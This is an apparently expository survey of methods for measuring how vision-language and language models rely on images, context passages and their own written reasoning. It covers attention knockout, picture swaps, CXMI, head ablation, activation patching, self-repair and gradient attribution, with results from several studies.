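Ye and colleagues built pairs of coordinate plots to test whether a model uses the picture. One question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. That point is at (−1, −1) in the first plot and (6, −1) in the second, and everything else is the same. The model gets credit for the pair only if it answers −1 to the first and 6 to the second, so a model that ignores the picture gives the same answer to both and scores zero. They also included pairs in which the plot changes but the correct answer does not, so that a model could not succeed by changing its answer whenever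 the plot changed.

Such pairs can reveal losses that ordinary benchmarks miss. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning on geometry problems with real diagrams, accuracy on those problems rose from 0.175 to 0.436 in one run and 0.453 in another. In the same two runs, the share of pairs in which the model correctly located and read a named point fell from 0.455 to 0.407 and 0.413.

Ye and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on plots paired with questions, hardly any of which could be answered without looking at the plot. Its accuracy at finding and reading the right point rose from 0.425 to 0.875 on plots with more points than any in its training. When grey canvases replaced the test plots, accuracy was zero. Training for 30 steps on grey canvases produced almost none of the improvement that 30 steps on real plots did.

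Scores for correct pairs still depend on skill as well as reliance. If a model changes its answer with every plot but misreads the coordinates, it scores zero even though it relies completely on the picture. A measure of reliance should also count how often the answer changed and how often it moved towards the new value.

### Blocking attention to the picture

Attention knockout keeps the image in the input but stops chosen tokens from attending to it. Researchers add $-\infty$ to the match scores between those tokens and the image before the softmax, which sets these attention weights to zero and redistributes the lost attention over the remaining tokens. Vectors that already contain information from the image keep it, so the test measures only the direct effect of the image on the chosen tokens.

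Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, applied attention knockout to Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model with 64 layers. They define the knockout loss as

$$\Delta_{\text{KO}}(\ell, \tau) = A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{KO}}(\ell, \tau)$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the same model's accuracy without the block (not the accuracy of a base model before fine-tuning) and $A_{\text{KO}}$ is its accuracy with it. The block applies to the answer's tokens, in layers from $\ell$ upwards throughout the answer and in every layer once the model has generated $\tau$ tokens. The researchers could also block attention from the question's tokens separately.

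The first comparison was between answers the model gave at once and answers it gave with step-by-step reasoning of up to 120 words. The tasks included counting the shapes of a given colour in a simple picture and counting objects in photographs.

When the model answered at once, blocking the answer's tokens caused no observed loss of accuracy. Blocking the question's tokens reduced accuracy if the block began below about layer 44 for the simple pictures or layer 24 for the photographs. This suggests that the model had already moved what it needed from the image into the question's vectors.

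Step-by-step answers did need direct access to the image. On one set of 50 simple pictures, blocking the image from the start of the answer lowered accuracy by 24 to 28 percentage points, depending on technical settings. Blocking it after 32 tokens still caused about two thirds as much loss as blocking it after the first token, but blocking it after 64 tokens caused little loss. With photographs, the loss was already small when the block began after 32 tokens. The two kinds of answer also differed in this way on simple pictures in InternVL3-14B, a model from another family.

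A control experiment kept the instruction to reason step by step but forced the model to begin with its final answer. The loss disappeared, so the instruction alone did not cause it. The loss may still come from the length of step-by-step answers rather than the reasoning in them, because the block covers more tokens when the answer is longer.

If fine-tuning teaches a model to write out its reasoning, the knockout loss for its answers may be higher after training than before, even if the total effect of the picture stays the same.

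### Information that is already in the text

To find out why the need for direct access to the image fades, Osaka and colleagues added descriptions to the input. One listed the colour, shape and position of every object without giving the count. With this description, blocking the image no longer lowered overall accuracy. Blocking it still lowered accuracy when the list left out the colours, or when the added text was unrelated and of the same length.

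Another test used conversations with two questions. The first asked which quarter of the picture contained, for example, the only red triangle, and the second asked how many blue objects were in that quarter. When the first answer gave only the correct location, such as "lower right", blocking the picture during the second answer still made that answer worse, because the model had not written down the objects' colours. A first answer that also listed the objects' colours and shapes prevented this, but one of equal length that listed only shapes did not.

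The results were similar for real photographs from the GQA dataset when the question's tokens also could not attend to the image. But the full descriptions in this test contained the correct answer, so the model could be expected to manage without the image. When the question's tokens could attend to the image, the loss was small even without a description.

The visible text was not the whole explanation. In another experiment, the researchers took the first 64 tokens of a response and had the model continue from them twice, once with and once without access to the image from the question's tokens. From token 65, they blocked access from the answer as well:

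| Conditions under which the model wrote the first 64 tokens | Question's access during the replay | Accuracy without block on answer | Accuracy with block on answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question had access | Allowed | 87% | 81% |
| Question had access | Blocked | 80% | 66% |
| Question had no access | Allowed | 83% | 67% |
| Question had no access | Blocked | 69% | 33% |

Within each pair of rows the text was identical, but the block lowered accuracy more when the question's tokens had no access to the picture. The vectors for that text must therefore have contained different information about the picture. Some of the largest losses came from answers that only the object from the first question was present. In the original responses, when the question's tokens had no access, this mistake made up 43 of the 67 errors after a block at token 64. A model that cannot attend to a picture may answer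 that objects are missing, much as it might if the picture were replaced with a grey rectangle.

Osaka and colleagues also chose when to apply the block based on what each response contained. Blocking just before the model wrote the first relevant colour lowered accuracy by 16.7 percentage points. Blocking after the model had written enough to determine the count did not lower accuracy overall.

They repeated this comparison with a swap inside the model. In every layer, they replaced the key and value vectors stored for the image with those from a picture in which some objects had other colours, which changed the correct count. They kept the text vectors that the model had computed with the original picture. The model's answers shifted towards the new picture's count when the swap came before it had written the colours, but not when the swap came afterwards.

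The swap helps rule out disruption of the model as the only cause of the earlier loss. Recolouring an object in an irrelevant part of the picture lowered accuracy by just 1.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.3 to 4.6). Reinserting the original picture's own keys and values changed none of the checked responses.

Something other than writing down the colours may have made the image unnecessary. By the later stage, the model had also generated more text, and its answer may already have been fixed. The researchers tested the two stages only in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and only on simple pictures.

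Osaka and colleagues warn that a model may still be using the image when the knockout loss is zero. In the later stage of their experiment, the answer still depended on the image through the colours the model had written. Other routes can also compensate for a blocked one. And because the loss is a difference in overall accuracy, it will be zero if a block makes five correct answers wrong and five wrong answers correct.

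*On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* used a similar test and found that models hardly needed the image tokens after about 200 generated tokens. On 300 questions from each dataset, the researchers deleted the image's stored key and value vectors at different points in the reasoning. Early deletion clearly reduced accuracy. Later deletion could have had less effect partly because some responses had already ended.

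That 200-token threshold is much later than the 64 tokens in Osaka and colleagues' counting task. The model may need to take more facts from the picture on a difficult problem before it can continue in text alone, so neither number should serve as a general rule.

The test-time scaling study also cut off the written reasoning after 300 tokens and asked for an answer. For Qwen3-VL-4B, this lowered accuracy by 11.3 points on WeMath, a set of mathematics problems, but raised it by 0.8 points on questions about everyday scenes. On the mathematics problems, the model evidently still needed the reasoning it writes after the first 300 tokens, when the image tokens themselves seem to matter little.

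### The model's own reasoning as a source

Once a model has written down what it needs from a picture, researchers can also test its own text as a source. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models reason about one picture, then replaced it with a similar picture that had a different correct answer. They kept the written reasoning, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and let the model continue. They did this with 800 pairs of pictures and 15 models.

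The largest Qwen3-VL model trained for long reasoning answered 88.8% of questions correctly when it received the second picture from the start. When the picture changed after the reasoning, accuracy fell to 34.1%. This swap gave the new picture to the whole model, unlike Osaka and colleagues' internal swap, so the text's vectors could reflect it too. The original picture had affected the answer mainly through the reasoning the model wrote about it. However, the test is demanding because that reasoning already included an answer, which the model had to contradict.

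The models could still use the new picture. When the user asked the same Qwen3-VL model in a separate message to check the image again, its accuracy rose to 85.4%. The model also attended to the image much more after the user's message than after its own sentence about checking. Attention and use rose together within this one model, but the experiment does not show that the attention caused the improvement.

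Models trained for long reasoning did worse than their ordinary counterparts. Changing the picture lowered the score of Qwen3-VL-32B's reasoning version by 48.3 points and that of its ordinary version by 17.9. Shi and colleagues attribute this to reasoning models writing more text, because models tend to follow what they have already written. The comparison doesn't distinguish how training affects a model's use of a given text from how it affects the amount of text the model writes.

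One can also leave the question alone and change the reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took responses in which a model had reasoned its way to a correct answer. They inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. If the final answer was then wrong, they counted the error as having spread. A correct answer meant that the model had either ignored the error or corrected it. The table shows how often errors spread:

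| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, errors spread more often on harder questions, and the type of error was not the main reason. In Gemma, changed numbers and operations led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics but 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic. The models seem to follow the written steps when they can't easily find the answer without them. Within the exam questions, the share of errors that spread ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for "global facts".

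Some of these figures are probably too high. On a random sample of hard reasoning tasks, human annotators found that errors had spread in 24% of cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. Many of the supposed errors were correct answers that the scoring method had marked wrong. The ranking of the three sets of questions stayed the same.

Errors spread much less often in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, a model trained for reasoning, on the two harder sets of questions. Jia and Mu think such training taught the model to check its steps. But they compared different models, not one model before and after reasoning training. They also changed only steps after the model's main thinking section, so if that section remained in the input, the model could have taken the correct result from there. A comparison between Gemma and its base model failed because the base model rarely wrote its reasoning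 in separate steps.

The low rates for DeepSeek may not contradict Shi and colleagues' finding that reasoning models stick to their text, because the tests differ. An altered step conflicts with the question and the steps around it, which gives the model several ways to detect the error. In Shi and colleagues' test, the reasoning is consistent with itself, and only the picture conflicts with it. Reasoning training could make a model better at finding mistakes within its text and worse at checking that text against an image.

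Deletion and replacement can also give opposite results for the same reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models on four tasks, each with two possible answers. When they replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Answers changed more often when they replaced it with reasoning containing a mistake that led to the opposite answer. On a task about spotting anachronisms, more than half of the answers changed in every model.

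The models could evidently spot most anachronisms without written reasoning, but they still followed misleading reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis tests whether the model needs it, and replacing it with a misleading version tests whether reasoning can override the answer the model would otherwise give, so neither test is the single correct measure of reliance.

Cox and colleagues also trained probes to predict the final answer from the models' vectors at the last token before the reasoning began. Given one example that ended in "yes" and one that ended in "no", the probes ranked them correctly more than 90% of the time on most tasks. They did worse on logical deduction (69–88%), where written reasoning generally helped the models more. Shifting the vectors in the direction a probe had found changed the final answer more often than an equally large shift in a random direction.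 So in many cases the model seems to have settled on an answer before it wrote any reasoning. If such a model attended more to its reasoning after fine-tuning, the reasoning might still have little effect on its answers.

### Passages and other text

Researchers in machine translation faced the same problem when they gave models the sentences before the one to translate. To translate "It always welcomes the misguided lamb" into German, a model has to know what "it" refers to. If the previous sentence was about the Church, the right pronoun is "sie", because the German word for church is feminine. Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, introduced a measure of how much a model uses such context, called conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI):

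$$\mathrm{CXMI}(C \to Y \mid X) = H_q(Y \mid X) - H_q(Y \mid X, C) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{q(y_i \mid x_i, C_i)}{q(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the sentence to translate, $C_i$ its context, $y_i$ the reference translation and $q$ the probability that the model assigns to it. $H_q$ is the cross-entropy, which is lower when the model predicts the translation better. If context raises the probability of a translation from 0.2 to 0.6, that sentence contributes $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. Visual information gain, which *Focusing Where Vision Matters* used to select training data, applies the same idea to images.

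Fernandes and colleagues use the same model for both probabilities, because a difference between a model trained with context and one trained without it might come from their architecture, training or random seeds. They therefore trained one model on inputs with varying amounts of context. This also makes unfamiliar inputs less of a problem, since the model learned to translate with little context as well as with more.

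They then tried to make models use more context by replacing random words of the current sentence with a placeholder during training, which made the surrounding sentences more useful. The more words they replaced in training, the higher the CXMI was in tests on complete sentences. One model trained this way also chose "sie" in the example about the Church, where the ordinary model with context had chosen "es".

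CXMI measures how much context helps a model predict the reference translation, which is not quite the same as how much the model relies on context. Suppose context raises the probability of half the translations from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers the other half from 0.4 to 0.2. CXMI is then zero, although context affected every translation. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) extends the measure to single sentences and words, which would reveal these opposite effects.

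Most recent studies of text context set it against what the model remembers. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, did so before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. They gave each model a false claim, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and counted how often it followed the claim instead of its memory. The claim came either as one short sentence or as a coherent passage with invented details:

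| Model | Short sentence, before tuning | Short sentence, after tuning | Passage, before tuning | Passage, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Instruction tuning seems to have greatly reduced reliance on context when the context was short sentences, but to have changed it little when the context was passages. Pandere and colleagues conclude that the tuned models became more sceptical of unsupported claims, not of context in general. However, the base models followed the passages almost every time, so the passage test could not have detected an increase in reliance.

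A conflict test also can't show which of the two sources changed. The tuned models may have given less weight to the sentence or recalled the true fact more strongly. Results depend on the task too. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts with memory had little effect on tasks that required little knowledge but considerably impaired performance on tasks that required a lot.

The examples used in fine-tuning may explain some changes in context use. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three common instruction datasets depended on the context supplied with them. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) tested the effect of training data directly by fine-tuning Qwen3 models of five sizes on exam questions, each preceded by eight documents. In different training runs, none, four or all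 of the documents came from the question's subject. They then tested the models with documents that supported the correct answer, with documents that supported a wrong answer, and with no documents.

Models trained with more relevant documents did better than other fine-tuned models when the test documents supported the correct answer, and worse when the documents were misleading or absent. The number of documents can't explain the difference because it was the same in every training run. The disadvantage without useful documents persisted even when test questions used the format that the models trained on irrelevant documents had learned, so an unfamiliar input format doesn't explain it either. Because the comparison is between fine-tuned models, it shows the effect of relevant documents in training, not the total change from the original Qwen3 models.

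Uzunoglu and colleagues also compared models trained with eight relevant documents and models trained with none. The models trained with documents gave them more attention mass, mainly in the middle layers, so attention and reliance rose together. In another experiment, training only the attention modules made models better at using supporting documents and easier to mislead than training only the feedforward networks did. But training the attention modules can change what heads pass on as well as where they attend, so the higher attention weights may not be why the models depended more on the documents.

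## What do ablation, activation patching and attribution inside the model add?

Replacing a source shows how much it matters, but it doesn't show which heads carry its content to the answer. If attention to an image rose in 40 heads and none of them affects the answer, the rise cannot explain a change in the model's reliance on the image. Researchers intervene on the heads themselves to find out which ones matter.

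### Ablation

To ablate a head, a researcher replaces its output and measures how the model's answer changes. Zero ablation uses zeros as the replacement, mean ablation uses the head's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses the head's output on one other input.

The type of ablation affects the result. Suppose a head adds 3 points to the lead of "four" over "six" when the picture has four holes, 2 points on an average picture, and 1 point when the picture has six holes. If nothing else in the model reacts, zero ablation lowers the lead by 3, mean ablation by 1, and resample ablation with the six-hole picture by 2. Resample ablation fits the definition of reliance best because it removes only the part of the head's contribution that depends on which of the two pictures the model received. Zero ablation also removes the support the head gives "four" regardless of the picture.

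Zeros can also be unlike anything the head normally produces, so later layers receive vectors they never received in training. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an internal state.

Ferrando and colleagues cite early studies in which researchers removed a significant fraction of a model's heads without much loss of performance. A rise in attention averaged across all heads may therefore come largely from heads that are not needed for the task.

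### Activation patching

Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, the technique that Konda applied to elliptic curves. For the hole-counting task, the procedure would be:

1. Choose two inputs that differ only in the fact of interest, such as the same question with a four-hole picture and with a six-hole picture.
2. Run the model on one input and store its internal states.
3. Run the model on the other input, but overwrite one state, such as the output of one head at the final token, with the stored version.
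4. Let the rest of the model run as usual, and measure how far the answer moves.
5. Repeat this for other heads, layers and positions.

The pair of inputs determines what activation patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the sentence "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in states from "The Louvre is in" reveals where the model processes the landmark, while patching in states from an Italian translation reveals where it represents the language. Similarly, two pictures that differ only in the number of holes can reveal heads that pass on the number, but not heads that recognise the game, because those heads do the same thing on both pictures.

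Researchers usually score the result by the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For two answers, the measure is

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{four}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{six})$$

and the effect of a patch is the change in LD. Every head adds its output to the same vector, so the heads' direct contributions to LD approximately add up. Probabilities distort them, because the same addition moves a confident model's probability much less. Accuracy registers nothing until the top answer changes. The logit difference also ignores heads that merely make some number likely, since these raise both logits equally. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference partly because it can detect components that work against the correct answer.

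The measure can also mislead when the unpatched model strongly favours "six". A patch that damages the model in general will then make it less certain, which shrinks the lead of "six" even if the patch carried no information about the holes. Looking at each answer's logit or probability separately helps to detect this.

### Restoring and disrupting an answer

Patches can go in either direction. A disrupting patch puts a state from the six-hole run into the four-hole run. If "four" loses its lead, the model needed the original state to maintain its answer. A restoring patch puts a state from the four-hole run into the six-hole run. If "four" takes the lead, that state was enough to restore the answer, given everything else in the model.

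Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these tests can give different results. Suppose that component C produces the answer from what it receives from A and B:

| How C works | Disrupting A alone | Restoring A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | Breaks the answer | Has no effect |
| C needs only one of them | Has no effect | Restores the answer |

They also describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. When random words replace both words, restoring only the head's output does not bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring only the neuron's activation does, because that activation already reflects the head's output. So recovering the answer by restoring a late state is not evidence that earlier heads were unimportant.

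Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, score removal and recovery separately. They gave Pythia-410M, a small language model, long strings of the letters A, B and C, and measured how the numbers of Bs and Cs shifted its preference between two arbitrary words. If $\Delta$ is this shift in the intact model and $\Delta_{\text{abl}}$ is the shift after ablating a set of heads, their removal score is

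$$1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{abl}}|}{|\Delta|}$$

Recovery measures how closely the preference followed when the heads' outputs were replaced with averages from strings with the opposite counts. A single head scored 0.91 for removal and 0.97 for recovery when all the Bs came first, but 12 heads scored only 0.66 and 0.76 when all the Cs came first.

The heads that mattered for one arrangement of the letters did not always matter for another. When the researchers selected eight heads on one arrangement and tested them on another, recovery scores ranged from 0.89 down to −0.84. A negative score means that patching moved the output further from the target. Some of the findings still carried over to ordinary language. Ablating eight heads chosen only on letter strings lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on a task of judging which of two claims more reports supported, compared with 0.8 points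 for random heads from the same layers. Because a head's importance can depend heavily on the input, a comparison between a base model and a tuned model needs the same inputs for both.

A patch may also change the answer for a reason other than the one being tested. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied questions about clock times in Qwen2.5-7B. Ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on the other kinds of question. For the most important of these heads, restoring its original output on the question's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved this head's state from an addition question into a matching subtraction question. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, which on its own would suggest that the head carried the instruction to add. But a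 state from another subtraction question raised it more, by 1.338, so the head evidently carried general context rather than the operation.

The hole-counting experiment could use the same kind of control, by patching a state from one six-hole picture into a run on a different six-hole picture. If that changes the answer as much as patching in a state from a four-hole picture does, the head is probably passing on something other than the number of holes.

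### An audit of head ablation

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) tested how reliable ordinary head ablation is in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. In the main task, which was copying, the model received four words followed by the first three again and had to supply the fourth.

Huang's first finding was an error in an existing program for ablating GPT-2's attention heads. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's heads end to end and then multiplies the result by the output matrix, which mixes them. The program zeroed a head-sized slice after this multiplication, when every slice already contained contributions from all the heads. A correct program zeroes the slice before the multiplication. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

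The performance measure must also be able to change when a head is ablated. GPT-2 small scored 0% on simple addition, so its accuracy could not fall any further. It scored 99.5% on copying, where it could become much less confident without changing its top answer. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases. Fine-tuning makes this problem worse because it often raises accuracy to near its limit. If accuracy rises from 60% to 99%, ablating a head may lower it by fewer percentage points than before, even if the head contributes just as much.

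Finally, Huang took the five heads with the largest effects on one set of 100 examples and compared them with other heads on another 100. Ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for groups of five random heads and 0.051 for groups from the same layers as the selected heads. None of the 1,000 control groups of either kind had as large an effect.

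These controls show that the heads matter for copying, but not that they specialise in it. Ablating them also harmed performance on addition. The damage to copying was larger by 0.139, but ablating random heads produced a difference at least that large about 8% of the time. In a repeat with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056, and random heads matched it about 27% of the time. Four of the five heads were in the first two layers, where zeroing an output could disrupt many kinds of processing. On DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the selected heads passed the test for specificity. Huang used only zero ablation, so part of the effect in either model may come from the unnatural zeros.

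A suitable control task for a claim about images would be a set of questions that need no image. If ablating a head hurts performance as much on these questions as on questions that need an image, the head's importance is not evidence that it carries visual information.

### Heads that follow false text

*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied patching and ablation to five vision-language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It used questions that wrongly assume a picture contains some object. Models often answer such questions as if the object were there.

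The researchers paired each misleading question with a neutral one about the same picture. They then took one head's state from the neutral run and put it into the misleading run. Their measure was the advantage of the false answer over the true one,

$$\mathcal{L} = \log p(\text{false answer}) - \log p(\text{true answer})$$

A head's importance is the average fall in $\mathcal{L}$, over 256 examples, when its neutral state replaces its original one. A fall means the head was pushing the model towards the false answer, and a rise means it was pushing the model away from that answer.

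All five models had both driving and resisting heads. The driving heads' total score was about 1.5 times that of the resisting heads, but the resistance was more concentrated. The top five resisting heads supplied 27.2% of the total resisting score, while the top five driving heads supplied 14.0% of the total driving score.

Jiang and colleagues then zeroed groups of heads while the models generated answers to new questions. The table shows how often the models accepted a false assumption about an object:

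| Model | Intact | Driving heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4% | 22.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0% | 42.9% |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4% | 66.1% |

Ablating the same number of random heads left the rates close to those of the intact models, while ablating resisting heads raised the rates. The researchers identified the driving heads using only false assumptions about objects, but these heads also mattered for false assumptions about attributes and relations. In LLaVA-NeXT, ablating the driving heads lowered the rate for attributes from 65.4% to 33.0%. The researchers chose zero ablation because mean ablation made the generated text unstable, so replacing a head's output with its average is not always safer than replacing it with zero.

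This is good evidence that particular heads affect whether a model follows false text. It is weaker evidence that those heads use the image, because the two runs in each pair had the same picture and differed only in the question. A resisting head might carry visual information, or it might respond to the question's wording. Jiang and colleagues make no claim about what the heads process. Patching between two pictures with the same question would test more directly whether the heads use the image.

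If fine-tuning makes a model less likely to follow false text, as it did in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, it might have weakened the heads that promote following the text, strengthened the heads that counteract this, or both.

The study also tested a rival method that chooses heads by their attention statistics and then steers their attention. This method raised the rate of false answers in four of the five models and lowered accuracy on ordinary questions in all five. The researchers' method, which ablated the driving heads only when a detector signalled a conflict, lowered the rate of false answers in every model. Since the two methods also differ in how they intervene, the comparison does not prove that attention statistics pick out the wrong heads. The researchers' method also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions in LLaVA-7B, from 63.4% to 56.9%.

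### Redundancy

Both ablation and disrupting patches can miss a head or a source that matters. Suppose a picture and a caption each give the number of holes, and either is enough for the right answer. Let $a$ be the strength of the evidence from the picture and $b$ the strength of the evidence from the caption, and let the output be

$$f(a, b) = \min(1,\, a + b)$$

With both sources present, $a = b = 1$ and the output is 1. Removing only the picture gives $f(0, 1) = 1$, and removing only the caption gives $f(1, 0) = 1$, so neither source seems to matter. Removing both gives $f(0, 0) = 0$. Restoring either source alone then raises the output to 1, which makes each seem responsible for the whole answer.

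The same arithmetic applies to two heads that carry the same information, and it can make a comparison between models misleading. Suppose that in the base model only head A passes on the number of holes, so $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. Fine-tuning teaches head B to do the same, so $b$ is now also 1. Ablating head A lowers the output by 1 in the base model and by 0 in the tuned model. Someone who tested only head A would conclude that the tuned model had stopped using the picture, although swapping the picture would affect both models equally.

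Kadem and Zheng conclude that a component's importance can depend on the other components. Ablating heads in pairs or larger groups helps detect this dependence, but the number of groups grows quickly. A model with 900 heads has 404,550 pairs.

### Self-repair

In the example with the picture and the caption, the second source was contributing all along. In real models, a component may also change its output when another is ablated. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one layer's attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over their function. As a result, a component's direct contribution to the output was much less closely related to the damage from ablating it than expected.

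Self-repair is usually partial. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the Hydra study found that later components made up for about 70% of a loss. For example, if a head adds 2 points to the correct answer's lead and later components restore 1.4 of them when it is removed, ablation shows a loss of only 0.6. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair head by head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. Many heads in later layers showed it, but ablating them still left a small, noticeable loss. Self-repair appeared even in the last layer, which has no later attention or feedforward layer to compensate. The normalisation step before the output, which rescales the final vector, may account for some of it.

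Training could change the amount of self-repair as well as the heads themselves. Suppose a head contributes 2 points both before and after fine-tuning, but when it is ablated, the tuned model makes up 70% of the loss and the original model makes up none. The measured effect of ablation then falls from 2 to 0.6, even though the head contributes just as much in normal use. Swapping the picture avoids part of this problem, because the new picture also affects the components that compensate.

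### Gradients as estimates of interventions

Testing every head, layer and position by patching takes many runs. Attribution methods estimate the results with less computation. Most of them use gradients, the rates of change that Jain and Wallace compared with attention weights. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all inputs and internal states.

The simplest method multiplies each input by its gradient:

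$$\mathrm{GI}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

This would equal the effect of setting the input to zero if the output changed at a constant rate. Attribution patching applies the same idea to internal states. If $h$ is a head's state in the current run and $h'$ is its state in the other run, the estimated effect of the patch is

$$\hat{\Delta} = (h' - h) \cdot \nabla_h f$$

It is a first-order estimate that extends the slope at $h$ in a straight line to $h'$. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection between components (Ferrando et al.).

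The estimate fails when the slope changes between the original and replacement values. Suppose $f(a) = \min(1, a)$ and $a = 3$. Setting $a$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

Integrated gradients, a method introduced by Sundararajan and colleagues in 2017, averages the slope along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

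$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the example with two redundant sources, both gradients are zero at $a = b = 1$. At the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The gradient for each source is 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 afterward, so integrated gradients gives each source a score of 0.5. The scores sum to 1, the total change in the output.

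That seems a fair division of credit, but it does not reveal what would happen if one source were missing. Compare the redundant case with a model that simply averages the two sources:

| Measure at $a = b = 1$ | $\min(1, a + b)$ | $(a + b)/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output without the picture | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fall in output without both sources | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input for the picture | 0 | 0.5 |
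| Integrated gradients for the picture | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients gives the picture the same score in both models, although removing the picture affects only one of them. If fine-tuning turned the first model into the second, the score would not show the change.

Ferrando and colleagues report a more general result of this kind, which Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that averages over many combinations of inputs, can be unreliable for predicting how a model would behave on altered inputs. To say that a model relies on an input is to predict how it would behave if that input were altered.

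Adebayo and colleagues (2018) found that some popular attribution methods are insensitive to changes in the model. One can test for this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones. If the explanation stays much the same, it can't be showing what the network learned. A method that fails this test can't be relied on to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, since even a large change in the weights might leave its heat maps unchanged.

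Despite these results, attribution may still help in choosing which heads to test. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) scored heads by the gradient with respect to their attention weights. The scores correlated with the effects of modifying the heads directly and took over 96% less computation, which made it possible to study 50 linguistic phenomena in four models. The paper's results also suggest that models develop heads with overlapping functions during training, which is when ablating a single head is most likely to mislead.

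Li and colleagues prove a bound on the error for a related method, which scores each head by its direct contribution to the logit difference. If the other effects of an intervention add up to at most $\varepsilon$, the summed scores of a group of heads predict the effect of ablating or patching that group to within $\varepsilon$. The proof does not show that $\varepsilon$ is small in any given model, so that has to be checked by intervening on the model.

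### Attention fitted to ablation effects

Interventions can also be used to calibrate attention weights. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, started from the observation that attention is a better guide to influence in some heads than in others. They gave each head a coefficient $\theta^{\ell,h}$ and predicted the influence of a source $S$ as

$$\hat{E}(S) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta^{\ell,h} A^{\ell,h}(S)$$

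where $A^{\ell,h}(S)$ is the head's attention mass on the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples and blocked attention to random parts of each input 32 times. They then adjusted the coefficients until the predictions correlated as well as possible with the measured changes in the answer's probability.

The method was applied to passages in Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and to written reasoning in a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. On new examples, it predicted about as well as running many ablations on each example. A plain average over heads did much worse, particularly in Phi-3.5-mini. Attention weights therefore contain information about influence, but ablations are needed to learn which heads to trust.

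Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, extended the method to images. They divided each picture into regions and tested four vision-language models that write long reasoning. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they compared predicted and measured effects by rank correlation, and also blocked the five regions that each method ranked highest:

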